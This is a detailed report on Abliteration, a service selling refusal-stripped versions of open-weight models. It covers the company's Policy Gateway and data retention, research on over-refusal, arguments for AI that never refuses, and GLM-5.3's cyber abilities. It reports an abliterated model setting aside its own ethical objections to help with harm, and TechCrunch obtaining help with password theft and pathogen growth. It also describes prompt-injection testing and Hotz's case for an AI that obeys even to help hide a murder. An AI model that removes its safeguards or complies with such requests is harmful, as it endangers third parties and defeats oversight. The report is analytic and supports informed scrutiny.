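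Removing refusal can also impair a model's judgment, as it did in Reblitz-Richardson's edited Llama model. All the models in these studies were much smaller than GLM-5.3. A larger model might lose less, because one direction is a smaller part of what it can represent, and GLM-5.3's science results are consistent with that. But model family may matter as much as size, since Llama and OLMo-3 reacted very differently to the same kind of edit.

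### Objections in the reasoning

Anthropic also published part of its abliterated model's written reasoning about a user's request for help to "kill people". Wright says the model went through ethical reasons for declining, set them aside and decided to do what it could to help. Kumari likewise describes a model that recognised the risks and then followed the instruction.

Wright said the edit had removed the model's moral compass. The excerpt suggests something a little different, because the model set aside objections that it would not have had without some sense of right and wrong. This fits the evidence that a model recognises harm separately from refusing, and that the push towards refusal comes late. Removing that push could leave the earlier objections in place.

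But this is a single example that Anthropic chose, so it can't show how often the altered model raises objections or whether it ever acts on them. The few requests the model still refused may be cases where it acted on its objections.

A model's written reasoning is also an imperfect guide to the calculation that produces its answer, though in the unaltered model it did affect whether a refusal followed. When Anthropic wrote the start of that model's reasoning as if it had already agreed, the model complied 92 per cent of the time. In the excerpt from the abliterated version, the reasoning contained explicit objections, but the model still did not refuse.

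GLM-5.3 probably learned in post-training to write about ethical concerns before refusing, and the altered model may still write the concerns without the refusal, so it would be a mistake to read the passage as evidence of a struggle or a guilty conscience. The written objections could still be useful to operators. Irregular advised those running GLM-5.3 to monitor its reasoning as well as its actions, according to Help Net Security, and objections would be fairly easy for a monitor to look for.

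### The version Abliteration sells

Anthropic measured its own edit, and Abliteration's may be better or worse. Two teams can start from the same weights and choose different refusal directions, remove them from different layers, or accept more damage to the model in return for fewer refusals. A hosting provider can also store the weights less precisely to save memory, which may lower the quality of the answers. Abliteration doesn't publish its edited weights, so outsiders can't inspect these choices.

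Anyone with an account could still measure the results by sending the same questions to Abliteration's model and to an unaltered GLM-5.3, then comparing the answers. A useful test would include questions that have no answer, long tasks for an agent and explicit restrictions, as well as harmful requests. No independent comparison like this seems to have appeared. Anthropic and Irregular did not test the company's version, and neither did the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that assessed GLM-5.3 in September.

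The original and edited models would need to be scored the same way, because the scoring method greatly affects the result. CAISI gave GLM-5.3 61.1 per cent on ExploitBench, while Anthropic's count comes to about 12 per cent. Vonk explains that CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task and gave partial credit, while Anthropic counted only complete attacks. If Abliteration published a score calculated using CAISI's method, and a customer compared it with Anthropic's figure for the original, the edit would appear to have made the model five times better.

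Abliteration and Anthropic disagree about whether anyone should sell a model with its refusals removed, but both benefit from the finding that such a model keeps its abilities. The finding is a selling point for Abliteration. Anthropic's report called for governments to test GLM-5.3's successors, and its case would be weaker if removing the refusals ruined the model. Anthropic's figures agree with what Arditi and colleagues found in much smaller models, and the company's interest in the result is no reason to think they are wrong. But because both companies benefit from the result, an independent test would be more valuable.

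## What the company sells and what rules it applies

Customers use Abliteration's models through a web page or an API. They can pay extra for the Policy Gateway, which applies rules they write to the people using their account. The company itself sets very few rules about what users may ask.

Abliteration counts testing AI agents for banks and other large businesses among the first areas of strong demand, according to famesystems. Testers check whether an outsider could get an agent to take unauthorised actions by jailbreaking it or by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that the agent will read. For example, someone testing a bank's customer service agent might ask Abliteration's model for messages that could trick the agent into revealing another customer's balance.

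The company also targets customers who need unpleasant text in bulk. In *AI for trust and safety teams training toxic content classifiers*, it offers to generate abusive messages for teams that train their own filters to catch them. The home page has a similar tool for producing training data that other models refuse to write, though the example there is 10,000 customer-service conversations about refunds, which any commercial model would write.

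### Opening an account

The bank opens an account and receives a key, a long password that its programs send with every request. *LLMs for Security Teams* limits the service to authorised testing and research, and requires explicit written authorisation for any system a customer targets. The bank can easily authorise a test of its own agent. With other customers, the company appears to take their word that they have authorisation.

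Abliteration checks customers' identities only through payment details, which the payments company Stripe processes. The home page also invites visitors to try the model free, so some people may get their first answers without giving those details. SC Media, summarizing TechCrunch's 3 September interview with co-founder Devon, reported that the company had not yet introduced robust identity verification, which could mean that it plans to. But a few days later famesystems reported that Abliteration thinks such checks are bad at separating legitimate use from abuse, and that it warns against access barriers that would shut out smaller providers.

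The first objection is partly right. A passport doesn't reveal what its owner intends, and many criminals have genuine ones. But an identity check helps investigators find a customer after something goes wrong, and people who know that may be less inclined to misuse the service. A card payment also gives investigators a lead, unless the card is stolen.

### The Policy Gateway

The Gateway lets the bank apply its own rules to the tester's request, which would otherwise go to the model without them. To use it, the bank's program sends the request to a different address, where software checks it against a policy the bank has written. Each request has one of five outcomes.

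Suppose a customer writes to the bank's help service: "My new card still hasn't come, you idiots. Ring me on 555-0100." Depending on the policy, the Gateway could do any of the following:

| Outcome | What happens to the message |
|---|---|
| Allow | The model receives it unchanged |
| Rewrite | The Gateway removes the insult and passes on the complaint |
| Redact | The Gateway masks the telephone number |
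| Escalate | A member of staff deals with it |
| Refuse | The Gateway blocks it |

In one of the company's own examples, on its home page, the Gateway softens a customer's threat to sue over a refund, although most businesses would want to know about such a threat. In another, from *Policy Gateway*, a user asks for the last four digits of their own social security number, and the assistant replies that it can't share sensitive identifiers. The company labels this reply a redaction, although it refuses the user's request.

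Redaction works by recognising patterns. *Policy Gateway Security & Privacy* lists email addresses, telephone numbers, social security numbers, payment cards and API keys. Names and diagnoses don't follow such patterns, so a hospital would need another way to mask them. It would also need to know when masking happens, because that page describes masking the model's answer before the customer receives it, while the home page shows patient details masked before they reach the model. In the first case, the model still processes the details on computers that the hospital doesn't control.

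To decide on an outcome, the Gateway can check for categories of content, such as harassment or violence. It uses the category names from OpenAI's moderation system. A policy can also contain an allowlist and a denylist of terms. As of May, if the customer had written an allowlist, the Gateway refused any message that contained none of its terms. It also acted on any message that contained a term from the denylist.

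The sample policy in *Policy Gateway* has an allowlist of "Product docs", "Account support" and "Internal tools", and a denylist that includes "Illegal instructions" and "High-risk requests". If the Gateway matches these entries literally, it will refuse a customer who asks where a parcel is, because the question contains none of the approved phrases, and the denylist will miss any illegal request that doesn't use its exact words. The company presumably meant the sample as an illustration, but a customer who copied it could get the over-refusal they had paid to avoid.

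Customers can try out a policy before relying on it. In shadow mode, the Gateway records what it would have done and blocks nothing. A customer can also enforce a policy on a small share of requests, or have the Gateway suspend it automatically if refusals suddenly rise. Automatic suspension protects a business from a badly written policy that turns away its own ordinary customers. But refusals also rise when someone starts sending forbidden requests, so the Gateway could suspend a policy when the business needs it.

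### Whom the rules bind

The bank's policy can restrain its testers because they don't write it. The bank can give each team a key tied to one project, cap the team's usage and withdraw the key after misuse. If a tester asks the model for a phishing message to a real customer, the bank's policy can block the request, and the Gateway can log the attempt under whatever label the bank has given the tester. The tester could still open a private account outside the bank's controls.

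Someone who opens an account to commit fraud writes the rules and sends the requests. They have no reason to buy the Gateway, and if they did, they could set it to allow everything. The sample policy in *LLMs for Security Teams* already allows users to write attack code, because the product would be useless to security teams otherwise. It sends other requests, including those for social-engineering templates, to a human who works for the customer.

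In *Uncensored LLM API with developer-owned controls*, the company says the customer's application "owns legal, safety, and policy controls". Careless customers may be a more common problem than malicious ones. If a developer builds a public chatbot on Abliteration's model and sets no rules, strangers get the same freedom as the developer without an account. The company recommends the Gateway for applications with outside users but doesn't require it.

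Abliteration includes almost no safeguards by default and charges customers who want to add them, which makes it more likely that people will go without. As of April, Gateway plans started at $300 a month, with larger ones at $1,000 and $3,000. That is a negligible expense for a bank but not for a student or a single consultant. OpenAI and Anthropic include safeguards in their ordinary service, and a customer who wants looser ones may have to apply.

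### The company's own limits

The company says two bans apply to everyone, one on text describing child sexual abuse and one on text describing self-harm. Gizmodo and famesystems both reported the bans, but neither explained how the blocks work or described testing them.

Abliteration seems more likely to use a separate classifier for these two kinds of refusal than to have left them in the model, which would be difficult. Joad and colleagues found that refusals made for different reasons share much of the same mechanism, so an edit that removes nearly all of them is unlikely to leave two topics untouched. A classifier could check text without storing it, which would be compatible with the company's privacy policy.

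The limits may also be recent. In May the company still described ordinary access as unrestricted, with any rules left to the customer, and didn't mention the limits. The sample policy in *Policy Gateway* lists self-harm and sexual content involving minors among the categories a customer can choose to flag. It would be odd to offer these options if the company already blocked both for everyone, although a cautious customer might want a second check.

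Neither limit affects much of the company's security business. But they hinder one use it advertises, training filters, because a team teaching a filter to recognise encouragement of self-harm needs examples of it.

SC Media reported that Abliteration was also working on preventing violence, but gave no details. Violence would be harder than the other two subjects to block without refusing legitimate requests, which the company accuses its competitors of doing. A novelist, a historian and someone planning an assault can all ask about it in similar words, so a filter strict enough to stop the third would often stop the other two. The company would also have to decide whether "violence" includes biological weapons or an attack on a hospital's computers. Both can kill people, but a request for help with either may contain no violent language.

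### What the company keeps

By default, Abliteration records that an exchange took place but keeps none of its content. In *Zero Retention*, last updated in January, the company says it stores times, error codes, billing details and counts of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. It says it handles prompts, answers and images in memory, never writes them to disk and never trains models on them.

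The Gateway keeps a little more. If the bank turns on audit logs, the Gateway records the decision, the reason for it, the category or listed term that triggered it, and the labels the bank has given the user and the project. The bank could then see that a certain tester made a request at 2.32 in the afternoon and that a rule on authorised testing allowed it. It would have to keep a copy of the request on its own systems to see what the tester asked. The $300 plan kept the log for 30 days.

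Security teams have good reason to want a provider that doesn't store their prompts, which can contain maps of a client's network, evidence of unfixed flaws, and sometimes passwords. A provider that stored this material for many clients would be an attractive target for thieves. Some clients' contracts presumably also forbid testers from leaving it with another company.

If a customer had the model write a malicious program and the police traced an attack to that account two months later, Abliteration could give them payment records, which it typically keeps for seven years according to its *Trust Center*. It might also be able to show how many tokens the account used on the night before the attack, but a long session on malicious software can use as many tokens as a long session on an audit report. Nobody could show what the model contributed unless the text survived on the customer's computer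 or in some other company's records. Customers can also ask Abliteration to delete their accounts and billing records, though it may keep whatever the law requires.

This also makes it hard to see how the company enforces its terms. It says it investigates abuse and can suspend accounts, but it has no stored conversations to investigate. It could act on complaints from victims, look for unusual volumes of use or check requests as they pass through. The *Trust Center* mentions "anomaly detection", but alongside monitoring of whether the service is running, so this may refer to technical faults. The words "by default" also leave room for exceptions, such as keeping the text from a suspicious account, but that account's earlier conversations would already be gone.

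Zero retention alone is not unusual. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes the same arrangement for eligible customers. OpenAI's safety systems still evaluate each interaction. Some serious risks show up only across several interactions, so OpenAI has been developing a way to check for them while keeping zero retention. Anthropic had required businesses using Fable 5 to let it keep their conversations for 30 days. In August it announced a softer rule, under which companies that want zero retention would hold the data themselves, on their own servers or with certain cloud providers.

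These arrangements suggest that the company could give security teams privacy without offering it to everyone on the same terms. When a provider keeps no logs, very little evidence is lost if the customer is a bank with a signed contract and its own logs, but nearly all of it is lost if the customer is unknown and keeps no logs either. Abliteration treats both customers alike, and because it also filters very little, it is less likely than OpenAI to stop a dangerous request before the evidence disappears.

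### Prices and the October model

Abliteration used to charge about $5 per million tokens, whether the customer or the model had written them. It now charges separately for input and output. LiteLLM's *Abliteration*, a guide for software that connects programs to many different AI providers, gives the prices as of 26 October:

| Model | Context, in tokens | Input, per million | Output, per million |
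|---|---|---|---|
| abliterated-model | 262,144 | $1 | $3 |
| abliterated-model-large | 1,000,000 | $3 | $5 |
| abliterated-model-large-v2 | 1,000,000 | $3 | $5 |
| abliterated-model-large-flash | 1,048,576 | $1 | $2 |

Context is the amount of text a model can work with at once, including its own answer. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words, enough for a fairly large program or several years of security reports. Large v2, the version of GLM-5.3, replaces abliterated-model-large, which the company still runs for existing customers.

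If the bank's tester submits 200,000 tokens of records and gets back a 5,000-token report, the job costs about 63 cents on Large v2. An agent costs more because it usually sends the model its whole history again at every step. With a history of 100,000 tokens, 50 steps use five million tokens of input, which cost $15 before any output. The company charges a tenth of the normal price for input it still has cached from a recent request, which could bring the input cost below $2. LiteLLM warns that a repeated prompt doesn't always get the discount.

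The newest model on the list, Large Flash, went on sale on 23 October. It is a version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, from another Chinese laboratory, and it accepts images as well as text, as does the much older abliterated-model. The tester's report would cost 21 cents with Flash, about a third of the price with Large v2. The company advertised Flash to "product owners and defenders who need access to the most cyber-capable models".

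Wright (2026), in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’*, thought the launch was terribly timed. Earlier that week, researchers had disclosed two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about seven in ten websites, and businesses and governments were taking sites offline while they fixed the flaws. A cheap model with few refusals could help a small firm check its website that week or help someone find sites that were still vulnerable, and the company's rules would treat both customers the same way.

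Wright's article also says that GLM-5.3 powers the new model, but the company's announcement, which the article reproduces, names DeepSeek's model instead. Anthropic's measurements of an abliterated GLM-5.3 therefore can't show how well Flash works or how often it refuses. If "1017" stands for 17 October, Abliteration had its version on sale within six days. The change of supplier also shows that the business doesn't depend on Z.ai. If Z.ai stopped publishing its weights, the company could use models released by other laboratories.

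According to LiteLLM, customers can switch off the written reasoning on the other models, but on Large v2 that setting only shortens the reasoning and hides it. This matters for safety because Irregular had advised anyone running GLM-5.3 to monitor its reasoning, and a customer who hides the text to keep an application tidy can't monitor it.

### How far "doesn't say no" is true

The phrase "doesn't say no" is nearly true of the edited models. An earlier one refused 3 of 100 harmful requests in the company's own test. According to Wright, TechCrunch got help from Abliteration's AI with stealing passwords and growing a dangerous pathogen.

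The phrase "doesn't say no" is less true of the service, which forbids two subjects and whose terms let the company close accounts. A tester at the bank could run into refusals every day, all of them written by the bank. The phrase best fits customers who work alone and never buy the Gateway. Some will be independent researchers tired of chatbots refusing their requests, and others will be people whom every other provider was right to refuse, but the company has chosen not to find out who is in which group.

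## Why people want a model that does not refuse

Some people want a model that does not refuse because other models won't help with their legitimate work. Others believe on principle that an AI should obey its user whatever the request. The practical complaint has much better evidence, most of it from 2026.

### The complaints about Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only a few trusted partners could use, but much stronger safeguards. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), an older model, Opus 4.8, would answer requests on subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. A customer who set off the safeguards was supposed to get an answer, but from a weaker model than the one they had chosen.

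Complaints started almost at once. *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026), a report for The Register, described customers whose harmless questions the model would not answer. Anthropic had warned that this would sometimes happen, and said the safeguards triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average. But that average includes people who never mention a sensitive subject, so a biologist could have triggered the safeguards in nearly every session.

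Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company chose to block almost all biology queries at launch because it thought Fable 5 could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon. A more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The company also admits that harmful and beneficial biology can be hard to tell apart. For example, the blood pressure drug captopril came out of research on the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash, so early work on such a drug can look like work on a poison.

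Anthropic took the same approach to cybersecurity. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block to reduce the chance that a harmful one gets through. Fable 5 had a wider margin than any of the company's earlier models.

In June Anthropic widened its safeguards further. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to point out flaws in software, and the US government responded with export controls that took the model off the market for more than two weeks. Anthropic's tests showed that several weaker models could find the same flaws, so the technique gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic still trained a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and accepted that this would interrupt more routine coding and debugging. This is a strong example for Abliteration, because the safeguard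 disrupted ordinary programmers' work to prevent something that other models would do anyway.

An August update to the biology filter cut the number of requests passed to the weaker model by about 85 per cent. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests (those that could serve good or bad ends). If so, the great majority of the earlier interruptions did not prevent any harm. The filter still covered virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

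Some researchers objected instead to limits they couldn't see. According to Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, the safeguards would make the model less effective, without telling the user, when a request was aimed at developing advanced language models. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) wrote that Anthropic apologised after a huge outcry and promised to make these limits visible. Fortune also reported the change (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A hidden limit is arguably worse than a refusal, because the user can't tell that they need to look elsewhere. Abliteration would not necessarily remove such a limit, though, since a model that quietly does poor work isn't refusing.

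### How often models refuse harmless requests

In everyday use, refusals are fairly rare. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives refusal rates for three open-weight models on 100,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Beam refused 2.3 per cent, Nemotron 3 Ultra 2.7 per cent and GPT-OSS-120B 4.3 per cent. The collection leaves out toxic prompts, but a few of the rest probably deserved a refusal, so the rate of over-refusal should be somewhat lower than these figures.

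Researchers also use sets of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and refusal rates vary widely between sets. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on several such sets in August. On XSTest, an older set of 250 requests, the models refused between 0.4 and 2.8 per cent. On FalseReject, a harder set from 2025, they refused between 15 and 45 per cent.

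Jordan's figures for Anthropic's Opus 5 also separate the model's own refusals from requests that the provider's classifier stopped:

| Set of harmless requests | Stopped by the classifier | Refused by Opus 5 itself |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| FalseReject | 13.0% | 15.7% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 17.4% | 6.2% |

Across all 7,664 requests, some of them harmful, the classifier stopped 794 and the model refused 790. The abliteration technique removes only the model's own refusals. Someone who switches from Opus 5 to Abliteration's service also avoids the classifier, but they could do that by using an unaltered open-weight model from a host that adds no filter. About half of the benefit to a customer annoyed by Opus 5 may therefore not come from abliteration.

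On Product Hunt, Abliteration's creator complained that refusals are unpredictable, and that the same request gets different results from different models or after small changes of wording. Jordan's results only partly support this, because most refusals were stable for a given model. When a model refused a request from outside the harmful sets, Jordan resent the request four times. Between 2 and 15 per cent of these requests, depending on the model, got a mixture of answers and refusals, though the share depends heavily on how one treats borderline replies.

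Models differ widely in how often they refuse. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the same 141 requests for help with protein design. Some models refused less than 1 per cent, while Kimi K2.6 refused about 95 per cent. A scientist's chances of getting help evidently depended far more on which model they used than on what they asked.

The 141 requests consist of 47 tasks in three versions each. One version concerns an ordinary human protein, another a protein from a dangerous microbe, and the last a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms. Weidener and colleagues score each model with a standard statistic called Youden's J:

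J = (share of dual-use requests refused) − (share of harmless requests refused)

A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Kimi K2.6 refused 95 per cent of requests overall. Since each task had three versions, it must have refused more than four fifths of the harmless ones, so it can't have scored above about 0.16. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65 per cent lower than earlier versions of Opus and was no better at catching dual-use requests, which suggests that its extra refusals were mainly of harmless requests.

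The J score counts every refusal of a dual-use request as correct, even though these requests describe legitimate research. Researchers working on an antitoxin would consider many of those refusals mistakes, so the score probably understates the problem of mistaken refusals for the specialists most affected by it.

Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 requests that any responsible model should refuse. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused only one of 75 attempts. A biologist who wanted a model that almost never refuses could therefore have used one of these unedited, though it might not have been as capable as GLM-5.3.

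### Why a good filter still stops mostly honest people

Even an accurate filter can stop many legitimate users. In a made-up example, 100,000 people ask a model for help with security work, and 100 of them are attackers. A filter that catches 99 per cent of attackers and wrongly stops only 1 per cent of everyone else would stop 99 attackers and 999 legitimate users.

- It stops 100 × 0.99 = 99 attackers.
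- It also stops 99,900 × 0.01 = 999 legitimate users.
- Legitimate users make up 999 / (999 + 99), or about 91 per cent, of the people it stops.

Ten of every eleven people the filter stops have done nothing wrong, because legitimate users far outnumber attackers. A wider safety margin makes the proportion worse. If the provider accepted a 5 per cent error rate to catch every attacker, it would stop 4,995 legitimate users, which is 3,996 more than before, and catch one more attacker.

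This explains why the complaints are so common, but it doesn't show that the filter should be removed. In the original example, the filter stops one attacker for every ten legitimate users. Blocking that many legitimate users is well justified if the attackers want to start an epidemic, but not if they want copyrighted song lyrics. On these grounds, Anthropic's broad biology filter is easier to defend than its extra interruptions to debugging. The harm to a user who is blocked by mistake also matters, and getting a slightly weaker model is less harmful than getting nothing.

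The example also overstates the filter's benefit by assuming that attackers give up after a refusal. If many of them go to another model, the filter prevents less harm but still inconveniences the same 999 people.

### What defenders need

Security teams have the strongest practical case, since they often need the same material as an attacker. Suppose a company learns that a program it uses may have a flaw. Its security team attacks a test version to find out whether the company's copy is vulnerable, then installs the patch and attacks again. A failed second attack is good evidence that the patch works, but only if the first attack succeeded. The team needs a working attack to run these tests, so a general explanation of the flaw is not enough.

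Models tend to refuse requests for this kind of usable material. Jordan took 265 requests that a model had refused at least once, for things such as instructions or code, and rewrote each as a request to explain the same subject. The models then consistently answered 263 of them. Explaining a subject but withholding usable material may be a sensible policy for the public, but it is a poor one for a team that has to carry out the test.

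Companies that test AI agents have a similar problem. Testers need hundreds of hostile messages in different styles to check an agent for prompt injection. If a model refuses to help write them, the testers must write them by hand and will probably try fewer.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI models refuse to help people defend computer networks. The researchers, from the company Scale AI, collected 2,390 requests made by defenders in a competition in which American students protect networks against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2 per cent of the requests overall, 34.3 per cent of those for analysing malicious software, and 43.8 per cent of those for system hardening, the routine work of closing weak points before anyone attacks them.

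The models refused 21.8 per cent of requests in which students said they had authorisation, compared with 11.6 per cent of the rest. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to associate such statements with jailbreaks, since attackers often pretend to be security researchers. When the team rewrote refused requests without the statement, the refusal rate on those tasks fell to 13.7 per cent. Part of that drop may be chance, because a model sometimes answers on a second attempt even when the wording is the same.

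These figures are probably too high for current models. The study used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, all from 2024. It also detected refusals by searching for typical phrases and counted vague answers as refusals. Jordan found that phrase-matching can be badly wrong in either direction. For GPT-5 mini, it produced a refusal rate of 32.8 per cent, while judges who considered the whole reply put the rate at 20.9 per cent. The finding about authorisation may well remain true for longer than the exact rates, because a model still can't check whether a claim of permission is true.

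A refusal does more damage when an agent is doing the work, because a person can rephrase the question or use another tool, while an agent may stop halfway. Campbell and colleagues worry that an agent could report an incident as resolved when a refusal has left the system exposed. Biologists face the same problem when they use one model to run several linked design programs. Weidener and colleagues cite an earlier test of such work in which three of six leading models refused every task.

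The best real example is Hugging Face, which wanted AI help investigating a break-in to its systems by OpenAI's models. Safeguards on leading American models hindered that work, so the company used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

But Axios' account gives no sign that anyone had abliterated GLM-5.2, and the official version of GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's tests. This is strong evidence that defenders need models that will do security work, but much weaker evidence that they need one with nearly all its refusals removed, and few network defenders have any use for a model that will also help grow a pathogen.

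Two security firms in TechCrunch's report, which SC Media summarised, disagree about abliterated models. Fabraix prefers open models that it has fine-tuned, while Safe Intelligence sees some use for abliterated ones. The two approaches suit different jobs. Fine-tuning can train a model for a particular kind of attack and leave its other refusals in place, but it takes more work. An abliterated model is ready immediately and will attempt nearly anything, which suits a tester who needs a wide variety of hostile messages and can discard the bad ones.

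### Control over one's own AI

George Hotz, the programmer behind the driver-assistance company comma.ai, would want a model without refusals even if filters never made mistakes. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (2026), he proposes "Plan L, for local", in which people run their own AI and it never refuses them. He compares it to a gun, which fires whenever its owner pulls the trigger, and accepts that such an AI would help its owner commit or hide a murder.

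His more ordinary examples are more persuasive. Hotz wants an assistant that will find the cheapest hotel room without favouring its maker's business partners, remove the advertisements from a Kindle he has paid for, or make a printer work without an app that keeps trying to sell him ink. In each case, a company would prefer the AI to serve its interests rather than the user's. This worry will become harder to dismiss as more people let AI agents shop and deal with businesses for them.

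Removing refusals solves only some of these problems. An abliterated model would probably agree to break into the Kindle, where an unaltered one might decline. But steering people towards a favoured hotel chain isn't a refusal, so a model that does this would keep doing it after the edit.

The usual objection is that other people bear the harm. Amazon may lose some advertising revenue from Hotz's Kindle, but another of his examples is an AI that disables the drunk-driving detector in his car, which would put everyone else on the road at risk. Hotz says he is willing to give his life for freedom, but the other people on the road have not agreed to take that risk.

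Someone who agrees with Hotz could answer that the law already punishes drunk drivers and murderers, and that a free society generally punishes the act rather than restricting the tool. This is reasonable for many everyday crimes, but weaker when the culprit is hard to find or the damage is too great for punishment to remedy, as with a biological weapon.

Even if Hotz is right, his argument gives little support to Abliteration because it is about models that people run themselves. He writes that if he had a company serving a model, he "wouldn't want that smoke". Abliteration's customers don't run its model themselves, so they have only exchanged one supplier's rules for another's, although the new rules are much looser.

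Felix Kjellberg, the YouTuber known as PewDiePie, has built something closer to Hotz's idea. Tom's Hardware's *PewDiePie unveils ‘uncensored’ Ajax AI model built to run on home PCs* describes Ajax, a Qwen model that he fine-tuned and then abliterated. Ajax runs on the user's own machine, where it searches the web and handles email and a calendar. Privacy is a large part of the appeal, though an unaltered model running at home is just as private. Businesses care about privacy too. Anthropic has acknowledged that its 30-day retention rule for Fable "carries real costs for us with customers".

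Ajax fits on a home computer because it has only about 9 billion weights. GLM-5.3 is far too large for that, so for now people who want full control must either accept a much weaker model or buy very expensive hardware. Abliteration sells a way to avoid both, but its customers give up some of that control.

PewDiePie also doesn't go as far as Hotz. He drew the line at harm to other people or to oneself, and he describes Ajax, on a lawyer's advice, as "not designed to provide dangerous actionable instructions". Tom's Hardware found its practical limits unclear. His caution suggests that some people who call their models uncensored want fewer refusals rather than none.

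### Vetted access

Several developers offer their less restricted models to people they have checked, which addresses the base-rate problem. In the invented example, if half of the 99,900 legitimate users could skip the filter by proving who they were, the filter would wrongly stop about 500 people instead of 999. It would still catch 99 attackers, provided no attackers passed the checks.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the most restrictive. It gives a small number of trusted partners access to Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, for defensive security work. *Sovereign AI*, a Mozilla.ai post about the views of the company's chief executive, John Dickerson, said that only eleven companies could use a powerful model that Anthropic had recently released. Even if that number has grown, a local hospital or a self-employed tester is unlikely to be included.

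Being on the list doesn't guarantee access either. When the US government imposed export controls on 12 June, Anthropic had to shut out foreign nationals. It couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended Mythos 5 for everyone. Two weeks later the government approved its return for some US organisations, but other partners, in the US and abroad, had to wait. Dickerson had warned that a single policy decision could put a business built on one laboratory's model in serious trouble.

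Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives biology professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive safeguards. This addresses the complaint better than removing every refusal, because it relaxes the safeguards on the subject a person works on. It doesn't help amateurs, or students the programme wouldn't count as professionals.

OpenAI likewise reserves its cyber models for customers it has approved as defenders. These models are less likely than the public version to refuse security work. Applying is easy for a bank with a security department, but someone who discovers a break-in at midnight and has never applied won't have access when they need it.

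Z.ai combined vetting with an open release. While it held back GLM-5.3's weights in August, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. It also offered open-source maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, a scan of their code by a GLM model. Those who accept get a list of flaws to fix without needing access to an unrestricted model or the skill to use one. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet.

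According to Axios, Z.ai acknowledged that it would lose control of GLM-5.3 once the weights were public. Anyone the programme had left out could then download the model, including self-employed testers with good reason to want it and the criminals the vetting was meant to exclude.

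## How much danger the service adds

Someone who uses Abliteration to commit a crime may well get help, but perhaps no more than they could have got elsewhere. Marginal risk is the danger a product adds beyond what people could already do without it. Suppose 100 fraudsters use the service to write scam messages, and 95 of them would otherwise have got equally good messages from another model. The service then adds the harm done by the other five, plus any further harm the 95 do with the time it saves them.

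How much danger the service adds depends heavily on what its users could use instead. Someone with only a search engine gains a lot from a strong model that almost never refuses, while someone who could use the unaltered GLM-5.3 gains only the lack of refusals and the convenience of not having to run the model. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 public in August, and its abilities would remain publicly available if Abliteration closed.

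### What GLM-5.3 can do

In its September assessment, CAISI described GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet released and put it about four months behind the leading American systems, Kumari reports. Anthropic's findings broadly agreed. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built 50 complete attacks in 410 attempts, while Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organisations, built 56, a difference small enough to be chance. On a harder internal test, where the model had to take control of a running program, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4 of 100 tasks, Mythos Preview in 6 and GLM-5.2 in none. In another experiment, GLM-5.3 worked for a day with less than an hour of a researcher's attention. It found several unknown flaws in a web browser and combined them into an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page.

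Other estimates of the lag are somewhat longer. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared GLM-5.3 with closed models on an index kept by the research group Epoch AI. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives a lag of four to seven months for two earlier Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. These groups used different tests, so their figures don't necessarily conflict.

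For marginal risk, GLM-5.3's lead over the next-best model that an attacker could use freely matters more than its lag behind the leading American systems. An attacker can't simply use those systems instead, because some of the models in CAISI's comparison are open only to vetted customers and the public ones come with classifiers. According to Tom's Hardware, two other open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored zero on Anthropic's harder test. A model with a true success rate of 2 per cent would also score zero on 100 tasks about 13 per cent of the time, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. But GLM-5.3 does seem to have been a real advance on the models that anyone could already download.

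The DeepSeek score is also relevant to the cheaper model that Abliteration launched in October, an edited version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. On present evidence, that model is probably less useful to a skilled attacker than Large v2, though DeepSeek may have improved its model between Anthropic's test and the October release.

Building one attack is only part of breaking into a network. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes a broader test, made up of scenarios in which a model has to plan and carry out an attack in many dependent stages. *CyScenarioBench* cites AI's role in helping unskilled attackers as a particular reason for measuring this. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of the 13 scenarios at least once. In those three, according to Help Net Security, it used one compromised program to reach internal services, coordinated work across several machines, and wrote and repaired the scripts it needed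 to extract data.

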